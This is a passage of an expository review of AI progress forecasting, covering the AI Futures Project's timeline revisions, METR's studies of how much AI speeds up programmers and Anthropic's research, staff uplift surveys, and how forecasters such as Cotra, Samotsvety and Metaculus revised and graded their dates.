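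With so much room for judgment, a forecaster could choose inputs that produce a date they already had in mind. The authors acknowledge that they might have done this without realizing it. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates, though Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting the uplift inputs. All three anchors gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging.

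The AI Futures Project also changed how the model handles the period after an Automated Coder. Earlier versions assumed that AI systems benefit from better software immediately. The new version accounts for the fact that companies have to train a model before it can benefit, which makes very fast progress less likely. The project also corrected an approximation that ignored how much AI was already speeding up research, which would have made the predicted date of an Automated Coder too early.

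The authors also clarified that they are forecasting what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They had never settled whether they were forecasting that or what would actually happen. If a government restricts AI development in 2027 and the milestones arrive late, the delay won't show that the forecasts were wrong, and nobody will be able to observe how fast progress would have been without the restrictions.

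### The November 2026 revision

In August, the authors said that their dates were slightly earlier than before and that they were somewhat more confident, but they had to revise the dates again within three months. METR estimated in November that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, which gave the fastest progress of any author's, the August model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November.

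The outcome with a 4% chance concerned the quantity at the center of the model, although a forecaster should occasionally see outcomes that unlikely. That quantity had seemed furthest behind in February, but Lifland and colleagues now put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Either AI's contribution to research grew very suddenly, or at least one of the estimates was badly off.

The size of the surprise depends on METR's uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Taking 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale reduces the central figure of 2x to about 1.7x and the low figure of 1.3x to about 1.2x. Lifland and colleagues had already used 1.2x as an estimate of AI's contribution in May, so at the low end there might have been hardly any acceleration since then.

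They didn't have time to rebuild the model, so they kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. They also made several simpler extrapolations. The table gives the resulting dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
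| Growth in the uplift gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

Filtering is a sound way to update a model if its simulations included the right answer. With Kokotajlo's parameters, more than 96% of the simulated futures had less acceleration than METR's estimate implied, so the February date comes from the unusual ones that remained. If the speedup looked unlikely because of a flaw in the model, the later events in those futures may also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a flaw but reached no firm conclusion. Requiring the simulations to match the 1.2x in May as well led to later dates, because the two figures together implied slower growth than the November figure alone.

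All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

Others moved less far in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as the default. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes two objections to the model itself.

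Anthropic may have given its researchers more compute for experiments. Doubling this compute relative to its usual trend would make progress about 1.24 times as fast, with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli considers such an increase very likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. Part of the acceleration the authors attribute to AI would then come from the extra compute. The filtered model would be matching too high a figure, and its dates would be too early.

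The other objection concerns the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to an AI that outperforms experts in every field. In the AI Futures Model, this step mostly requires more AI research. Skeptics think it also requires data from fields where feedback is slow or hard to collect, and evidence that Anthropic's research has sped up doesn't settle that. Davidson (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* but is less skeptical, treating METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence.

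The November forecasts have a much shorter lead time than the ones they replaced. If nothing resembling a Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of 2027, the authors will have been wrong about the outcome they considered most likely. But a close case could be hard to judge, because the definition depends on whether a company would rather lose all its human researchers or all its AI, and no company is likely to face that choice.

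## Measuring AI's effect on research work directly

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of when an Automated Coder will arrive depend heavily on how much AI speeds up work today, and in August 2026 the project was choosing among estimates of that speedup from 1.04x to 4x. Benchmarks can't narrow that range much, because they mostly consist of tasks that a program can score. Researchers also have to decide which problem is worth working on and notice when a result looks wrong, which no program can score.

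A forecaster could perfectly predict AI's benchmark results, or be certain that AI will match top researchers on research tasks, and still have little idea how much AI progress would speed up. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with FRI, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, then estimate the chance that the rate of AI progress would more than triple.

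METR has tried to measure AI's effect on real work by timing programmers and, more recently, by examining internal data at an AI company. It said it ran the first study because researchers knew little about how AI affects everyday software development, and did not present the study as a response to failed forecasts.

### A trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized controlled trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were developers with an average of five years' experience on the open-source projects they worked on. They listed 246 tasks they already intended to do, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor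 Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

METR also collected predictions. The table converts each change in completion time into uplift, where anything below 1x is a slowdown.

| | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.64x |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 1.32x |
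| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The 95% confidence interval for the change in task time runs from +2% to +39%, so it barely excludes no effect. The evidence that developers overestimated AI's help is much stronger. Even at the favorable end of the interval, AI made the tasks take 2% longer, yet developers who had just finished the work believed it had saved them a fifth of their time.

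The conditions probably made it hard for AI to help. METR had found that maintainers can fix problems in their own code many times faster than outside contractors, and when a fix takes a developer only a few minutes, AI can't save much time. Someone starting a new project might have benefited more, even in early 2025.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed over 800 tasks. The following February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers, an uplift of about 1.2x, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, or 1.04x, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

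METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher than it measured, because AI had become too useful for people to give up. More developers declined to take part, since they would have had to do about half of their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided problems that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to persuade reluctant developers to join.

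Suppose a hypothetical developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 1.8 hours each and the other three to 24 minutes each. All ten tasks then take 13.8 hours instead of 20, an uplift of 1.45x. If she withholds the three tasks on which AI helps most, METR measures an uplift of only 1.11x.

Other problems affected the time measurements. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, the average time without AI would be too short. METR considered these problems less severe than the selection of people and tasks. It treats its estimate as a likely lower bound for these developers, but the data provide little evidence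 of how much higher the true figure is.

METR expects selection to get worse as AI improves, and every remedy has a drawback. It could run shorter trials at higher pay. It could assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. It could also give all developers the same fixed tasks, but then it would no longer be studying work they chose themselves.

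### Code that passes its tests

A model can score very well on software benchmarks and still save a programmer little time if she has to redo much of its code. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, examined solutions that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. All of them passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would have rejected roughly half.

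If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, an agent would produce acceptable work only 40% of the time on tasks at its 80% time horizon. Passing more tests could never raise that rate above 50%. The rejection rate probably isn't constant, but a forecaster who reads "80% success" as "four out of five jobs done" could badly misjudge the agent's value to an employer.

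A rejected solution can still be useful, because a programmer can tell the agent what to fix. METR warns against overestimating agents that get no human feedback or further work on their prompting and setup. METR would also have to repeat the reviews to find out how the rejection rate changes over time. If it stays the same, the amount of acceptable work grows in proportion to the benchmark score, but if it falls, agents become useful faster than their scores suggest. A person has to judge every result for work with no tests at all, such as the evaluation designs that Kinniment and colleagues asked models to write in November.

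### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The productivity of staff at AI companies matters more for the speed of AI progress than that of open-source developers. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating research there. METR published its assessment on November 5, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it. METR's team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

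METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgment to "most" of the staff who worked on it, so some may have disagreed. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
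|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The estimate of AI's contribution depends on how much progress sped up. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which implies a contribution of about 1.7x if progress doubled, but only about 1.3x if it sped up by 1.4x.

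The 80% figure is a judgment that METR calls substantially uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced its start in late 2025. At the time of the assessment, AI had mostly sped up Anthropic's researchers rather than replaced them. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

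### What outsiders can check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

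Readers can roughly check the pace on Epoch AI's index, where Anthropic's best public models improved about 1.7 times as fast between September 2025 and June 2026 as they had before. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out that explanation, but outsiders have to trust those scores because they can't test unreleased models.

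They can check much less about the cause. A faster trend looks the same whether it comes from AI doing research, more compute for experiments, or a person's good idea. Full access might not have revealed the cause either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure about it.

One episode shows why outside access is still worth having. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

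The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at that level. By Cotra's account, the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic told investors around the start of November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. If any value from 1.3x to 3x is believable, nobody can say exactly when progress passed 2x.

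METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it.

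### Employee estimates of uplift

Asking employees how much AI helps them is far cheaper than a trial or an eleven-week visit, and their estimates have been much higher than anything METR has measured. *wunan's shortform* discusses the figures Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5, in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of over 3x. The figure in the April 2026 survey was 4x. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about 12x from internal models.

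wunan didn't believe the Opus 4.5 figures, because METR's first trial had shown that people overestimate AI's effect on their own work. In that trial, the developers' estimate afterward was about 1.5 times the measured uplift. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated by the same factor, 12x would really be 8x, which is still enormous. But that correction comes from 16 people using much weaker tools, and nobody knows whether it applies to staff who run many agents at once.

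It is also unclear what the employees are estimating. Redwood Research responded to the 4x survey by asking what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Suppose an engineer who would previously have made one chart uses AI to make ten in the same time. She might call this a 10x uplift, but if the other nine charts are barely useful, her research has hardly sped up.

Counting output has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase still implies an uplift of more than 2x for individual researchers from coding agents alone.

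Surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any field. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own evaluations.

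Cotra checked the staff's estimates against the overall pace of progress. Effective compute grows through added compute and more efficient algorithms, and AI is speeding up only the algorithms. If algorithms used to provide half of the growth and compute still grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If they used to provide two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

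Better algorithms in turn require both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

rate of algorithmic progress = labor^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

With a = 0.5, making algorithms improve three times as fast with the same compute requires nine times (3²) the labor. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration, Cotra put the range at four to nine times. She then raised her estimate to about 10 times because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner.

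Her result is close to the 12x that employees report, but it depends strongly on a, which nobody has measured well. A threefold improvement would require an uplift of about 6x if a is 0.6 and about 16x if a is 0.4. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling progress would require an uplift of around 40x. If doubling progress takes a threefold improvement in algorithms, that estimate implies an a of about 0.3. With that value, an uplift of 12x would make overall progress about 1.55 times as fast, which is less than the 1.7x that METR attributes to AI in its central estimates but well within METR's uncertainty.

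### From the pace of progress to its cause

Benchmark trends show how fast models are improving, but predicting whether progress will accelerate also requires knowing why they are improving. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI adds research labor, the added labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He took METR's assessment as evidence that better AI adds much more research labor than he had thought.

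He learned less about the second step, where a shortage of compute for experiments could cancel the benefit of extra labor. A doubling of the pace shows that compute was not yet a severe bottleneck, but it could still become one later. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

This evidence changed forecasts much more than another point on a trend line would have. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and the AI Futures Project revised its dates within weeks of the assessment. These revisions rest on one team's judgment of one company over eleven weeks. The developer trials are more open because METR has published their data, but they had 16 and 57 participants, so their intervals are 24 to 47 percentage points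 wide.

Forecasts of uplift are also hard to grade. Anyone can look up a FrontierMath score, but METR would probably have to resolve a question about how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. METR can only do that if Anthropic gives it access again, and readers would have to accept the answer without seeing the main evidence.

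## How forecasters revise their dates and grade themselves

Nobody can yet grade a forecast that AI will match human workers in 2035, but forecasters keep revising such dates, and the revisions can show whether they react to news too slowly or too strongly. The main difficulty is that forecasters often change the milestone along with the date.

### Samotsvety's two forecasts

In September 2022, eleven members of Samotsvety gave a 32% chance that AGI would arrive within 20 years and a 73% chance that it would arrive by 2100. Samotsvety (2022) used the definition of AGI from the FTX Foundation, which had asked for the forecast. Under that definition, AGI is AI that would change the world about as profoundly as cheap AI that could replace all human labor. Individual answers to the 20-year question ranged from 10% to 70%, and the members had no time to write down their reasons.

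Four months later, Epoch AI asked for an update. Eight members took part, and Samotsvety (2023) reported average probabilities for AGI of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The median year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI was 2038. The average was 2041, pulled up by two late answers, 2050 and 2060. This time AGI meant a system that passes an adversarial Turing test against a person who has better general knowledge than 95% of the population and can consult experts.

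Samotsvety's new forecasts imply about a 50% chance by late 2042, compared with 32% before, though the group described its earlier probabilities as "a bit lower" than the new ones. The group said its forecasts changed because members had spent more time on the arguments, used the latest AI systems, and seen Microsoft negotiate to invest billions more in OpenAI. The group also now relied more on imagining AI progress year by year, taking into account a possible war over Taiwan, although some members still gave weight to simple rules that estimate the chance of success from how long people have tried and failed. The new definition may also explain part of the increase, since a machine could pass for a well-informed person before it had transformed the economy.

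Samotsvety doesn't seem to have published a group forecast for AGI since January 2023. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes Metaculus figures from February 2026 but still uses Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast. The group warned that its strong record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months.

### Metaculus's date for general AI

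Metaculus has kept the same question open since 2020, with the same definition. It asks when a single system will pass an adversarial Turing test, do robotic assembly from instructions, show expertise in many fields and pass difficult tests of reasoning. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because it includes robotics, but also too loose because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas.

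| Time of forecast | Median date |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 |
| Earlier in 2022 | mid-2057 |
| October 31, 2022 | 2040 |
| 2023 | October 2031 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 |

The 2057 and 2031 dates come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the 2040 date comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. They show that about two-thirds of the 26-year drop came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the release can explain only the later part of the drop.

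A crowd doesn't give a reason when its forecast changes, and its membership changes too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* suggests why forecast dates moved later in 2025. People had hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code would also make them good at messier work, such as organizing an event, but this mostly didn't happen. Much of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models more time to think, which companies couldn't keep extending without far more chips. Rob Wiblin, who wrote the piece, wasn't confident in this explanation. In February 2026 he added that dates were getting earlier again because new coding agents had impressed people.

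In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and general AI in November 2030. Over the previous four years, they had brought their date for general AI forward by about ten years but had hardly changed their date for weakly general AI, which had been 2028. The weakly general date may have stayed put because that milestone includes an Atari test, which AI companies have little reason to run however fast AI improves.

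### Cotra's dates since 2020

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The report used the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimated when someone could afford it. Epoch AI summarizes the model's output as an 8% chance by 2030 and a 47% chance by 2050, with a median of 2052.

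| Time of forecast | Median date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2050 | Transformative AI |
| 2022 | about 2040 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar |
| November 2023 | about 2036 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| Early 2025 | 2031 or 2032 | A less demanding milestone than in 2020 |

In 2022 Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she no longer thought AI would need to be able to do nearly all scientific research. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because that would soon produce AI that could do the rest. She had also found that her figure for computation per dollar in 2020 was nearly ten times too low, and AI had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters expected.

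The 2023 date comes from *AI Timelines*, a dialogue in which Cotra expected to wait 13 years, Kokotajlo four and Ege Erdil 40. By early 2025, Cotra had moved closer to Kokotajlo's estimate, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take a few hours.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the 2020 Bio Anchors report's assumptions have held up better than its critics' alternatives, but its forecast of transformative AI in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

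In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. She defined this as the point when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. Several other forecasters told her that 10% seemed a bit high. By March she again thought 10% was about right, and she considered full automation much more likely within three to five years than in 2026.

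### Cotra's grades for 2025 and 2026

Cotra recorded her forecasts for 2025 in AI Digest's survey on December 13, 2024, and graded them on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 result exceeded her forecast about a week after she made it. She had also somewhat overestimated public attention to AI.

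Her largest error was about revenue. She forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach about $17 billion a year, but they reached $30.5 billion. She first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which was about $17 billion. She then realized she had probably multiplied the survey's outdated starting value by a growth factor. Applying the same factor to the later estimate of that value, $6.4 billion, would have given about $24 billion and removed a little over half of the error.

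She set new forecasts for the end of 2026 on January 14.

| Quantity | Median (20th to 80th percentile) | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 24 hours (15 to about 40) | about a work week |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 174 in November |
| Combined annualized revenue of the three companies | $110 billion ($60 billion to $300 billion) | $100 billion by July, without xAI |

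All three medians look too low. She had also listed five tasks that she thought AI probably still wouldn't be able to do. One was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 showed that this prediction was wrong. But she had expected to be wrong about one task in five, so a single miss doesn't show overconfidence.

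Cotra revised her time horizon forecast after seven weeks. She had forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, above the long-run trend of somewhat less than 20, because growth might have sped up. In February, with ten months left, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, already half of her forecast. On March 5, Cotra called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

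Her new figure was more than twice her January 80th percentile, which suggests the January range was too narrow. The revision may also have gone too far. If METR's November trend continued from GPT-6 Astra's work-week time horizon, the horizon would be a little under 80 hours at the end of December, though that estimate is based on a different set of tasks.

### Why revisions should not be predictable

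A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to raise her probability, on average, already has a reason to raise it today. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to AGI by 2035. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a surprisingly capable model will come out this year, which would raise her probability to 70%. If no such model comes out, she will lower it to 20%. Her forecasts are consistent, because

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%

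If the surprising model would instead raise her probability to 90%, the average would be 34%, and she should say 34% now.

In this example, she has a four-in-five chance of revising down by 10 points and a one-in-five chance of revising up by 40. Her average revision is therefore zero, as the rule requires. The rule doesn't require increases and decreases to be equally common.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2035, and only loosely to median dates. If a forecaster always thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI in the coming year, her median date is always 6.6 years away. Each year without AGI therefore moves that date a year later, even though her view of AI hasn't changed. Metaculus's date was about 6.5 years away at the start of 2025, and over the next year it moved later by 28 months. The passing of time could explain perhaps 12 of those months, and the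 rest reflects forecasters expecting slower AI progress or a change in who was forecasting.

A forecaster's uncertainty should also shrink on average as evidence comes in. The AI Futures Project agreed in a reply to a reader, but said that uncertainty could easily grow in a particular year, especially if AGI starts to look further away.

### Earlier, later, earlier again

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts changes in 15 median forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of the forecasts are from individuals, including Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. The others are from Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, which sells AI forecasting tools.

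Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the dates moved earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus and several others moved their dates later, and only Todd moved earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier. The chart includes forecasters whose definitions only roughly match, and it rounds the time each forecast was made to one of four points.

Forecasters can all revise their dates in the same direction at the same time without violating the rule, because they may be reacting to the same news. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says he moved his date about one year earlier and considers that typical of people who follow AI closely. His reasons were useful coding agents, fast revenue growth, Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research, the jump in ability with Mythos, and evidence that AI was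 cheaper to run than he had thought. Most other forecasters knew about the same developments, so 15 revisions count as far fewer than 15 independent pieces of evidence.

A violation would show up over time, with one revision helping to predict the next. The group as a whole reversed direction in 2025 and again in 2026, which doesn't suggest predictability, but three periods are far too few for a test.

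AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists median AGI dates for Kokotajlo since 2018 and Lifland since 2021. Ignoring changes of less than about a year, Kokotajlo moved his median earlier in four steps, from 2070 to 2027, then later in three, to late 2030. Lifland moved his earlier in five steps, from 2060 to 2031, then later in two, to 2035. Each had made seven revisions by January 2026 and changed direction once. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, a series of seven would have at most one reversal about 11% of the time. Both moved their dates earlier again in 2026, and the chance of at most two reversals in eight revisions is about 23%.

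This is weak evidence that they revised too little each time, and the two records aren't independent. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date, mainly because of an argument Lifland had helped develop. Lifland attributes a 2024 change in his own forecast partly to spending time with people who had earlier dates. The oldest dates are also reconstructions from incomplete statements.

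There are reasons to expect slow revisions, though. Cotra wrote in 2022 that a large change would make her earlier views look less reasonable, which gave her an incentive to move too little. She also saw pressure in the other direction, because people around her criticized her dates as too late and hardly ever as too early. FutureSearch's post ends with its author feeling able to guess the direction of the next revision, which is a reason to make that revision immediately.

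### What different kinds of self-assessment can reveal

Scored questions show the size and direction of an error and keep forecasters from remembering their old views too kindly. Cotra suspects that before 2025 she underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated practical usefulness, the opposite of her errors for 2025. She can't check, because she didn't record clear predictions at the time. But a score doesn't explain why a forecast was wrong. Her revenue forecast would have received the same score whether she had misjudged growth or started from the wrong revenue figure.

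Grading a scenario, as the AI Futures Project does with *AI 2027*, can reveal problems in how its forecasts fit together. If revenue arrives on schedule but the abilities that were supposed to produce it don't, the scenario explained the revenue wrongly, even if the revenue forecast scores well. Summarizing the scenario's pace in a single figure hides such mismatches.

A written account of what went wrong can identify the mistaken assumption. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimated that they were about 20 times as long.

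He attributed this to an AI's ability to write its own tests for such tasks and use them to keep improving its work, so that an occasional bad decision does little harm. He had allowed for these tasks being easier for companies to train on, but had given too little weight to the AI's ability to check itself as it works. From this he knows which part of his next forecast to change, which he could not have learned from a Brier score.

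But whoever writes such an account chooses which errors to discuss, and the explanation may be wrong. In January 2026, Wiblin argued that most of the recent gains came from letting models think longer, which would soon become too expensive. By July he had partly withdrawn this argument, because Redwood Research had found that the cost of AI on METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of the cost of human labor.

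Forecasters who published a full probability distribution can also check where events fall in it. Wiblin quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March 2026 that the world was around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2019 and 2021. This presumably means progress was faster than in about nine out of ten of the futures he had considered likely. One person's percentile shows little about calibration, but if dozens of forecasters reported theirs and most were near 90, that would be good evidence the group had expected too little progress.

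Metaculus scored its AI forecasts in 2023, FRI has scored its tournament, and the AI Futures Project has graded its scenario twice. Epoch AI scored other people's forecasts in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* but does not seem to have published similar scores for its own. METR, Samotsvety and AI Impacts apparently haven't either, although Samotsvety publishes its members' scores on other subjects.

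Samotsvety and Epoch AI have a partial excuse, since their best-known AI forecasts concern 2030 or later. The predicted dates for many milestones in AI Impacts' surveys have passed, but outsiders have done the grading, and they don't always agree. For example, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts writing a high school history essay as achieved in 2023, the year the surveyed researchers had expected, although Rethink Priorities had judged early that year that AI couldn't yet do it.

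## Whether forecasts made since 2023 have been more accurate

Forecasts of benchmark scores about a year ahead have mostly been more accurate since the misses of 2022. It is less clear that forecasters have improved, because the questions, the people answering them and the data available to them have also changed. The closest to a controlled comparison is Jacob Steinhardt's contest, which used the same questions before and after its first big miss.

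### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 in each year from 2022 to 2025. The 60 to 70 forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy. The table shows the results of the first round, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
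| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | −37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | −10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0 | 75.3 | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4 | 66.6 | +3.8 |

The outcomes for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The error on MATH was partly due to timing. Minerva, a Google model trained on technical writing, scored 50.3%, and Google published it on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasters' 21% forecast for June 2023 would still have been too low.

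Small prizes and the limits of Hypermind's software may not fully explain the underestimates. The prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, and the software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026, with no such limits, and Minerva's score in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

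Steinhardt had been even more pessimistic about MATH than the forecasters, and he made his own predictions for the second round. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) records them and the reasoning from a one-hour exercise with his research group. Metaculus had opened matching questions by then. The table compares the median forecasts for June 2023 with two naive baselines.

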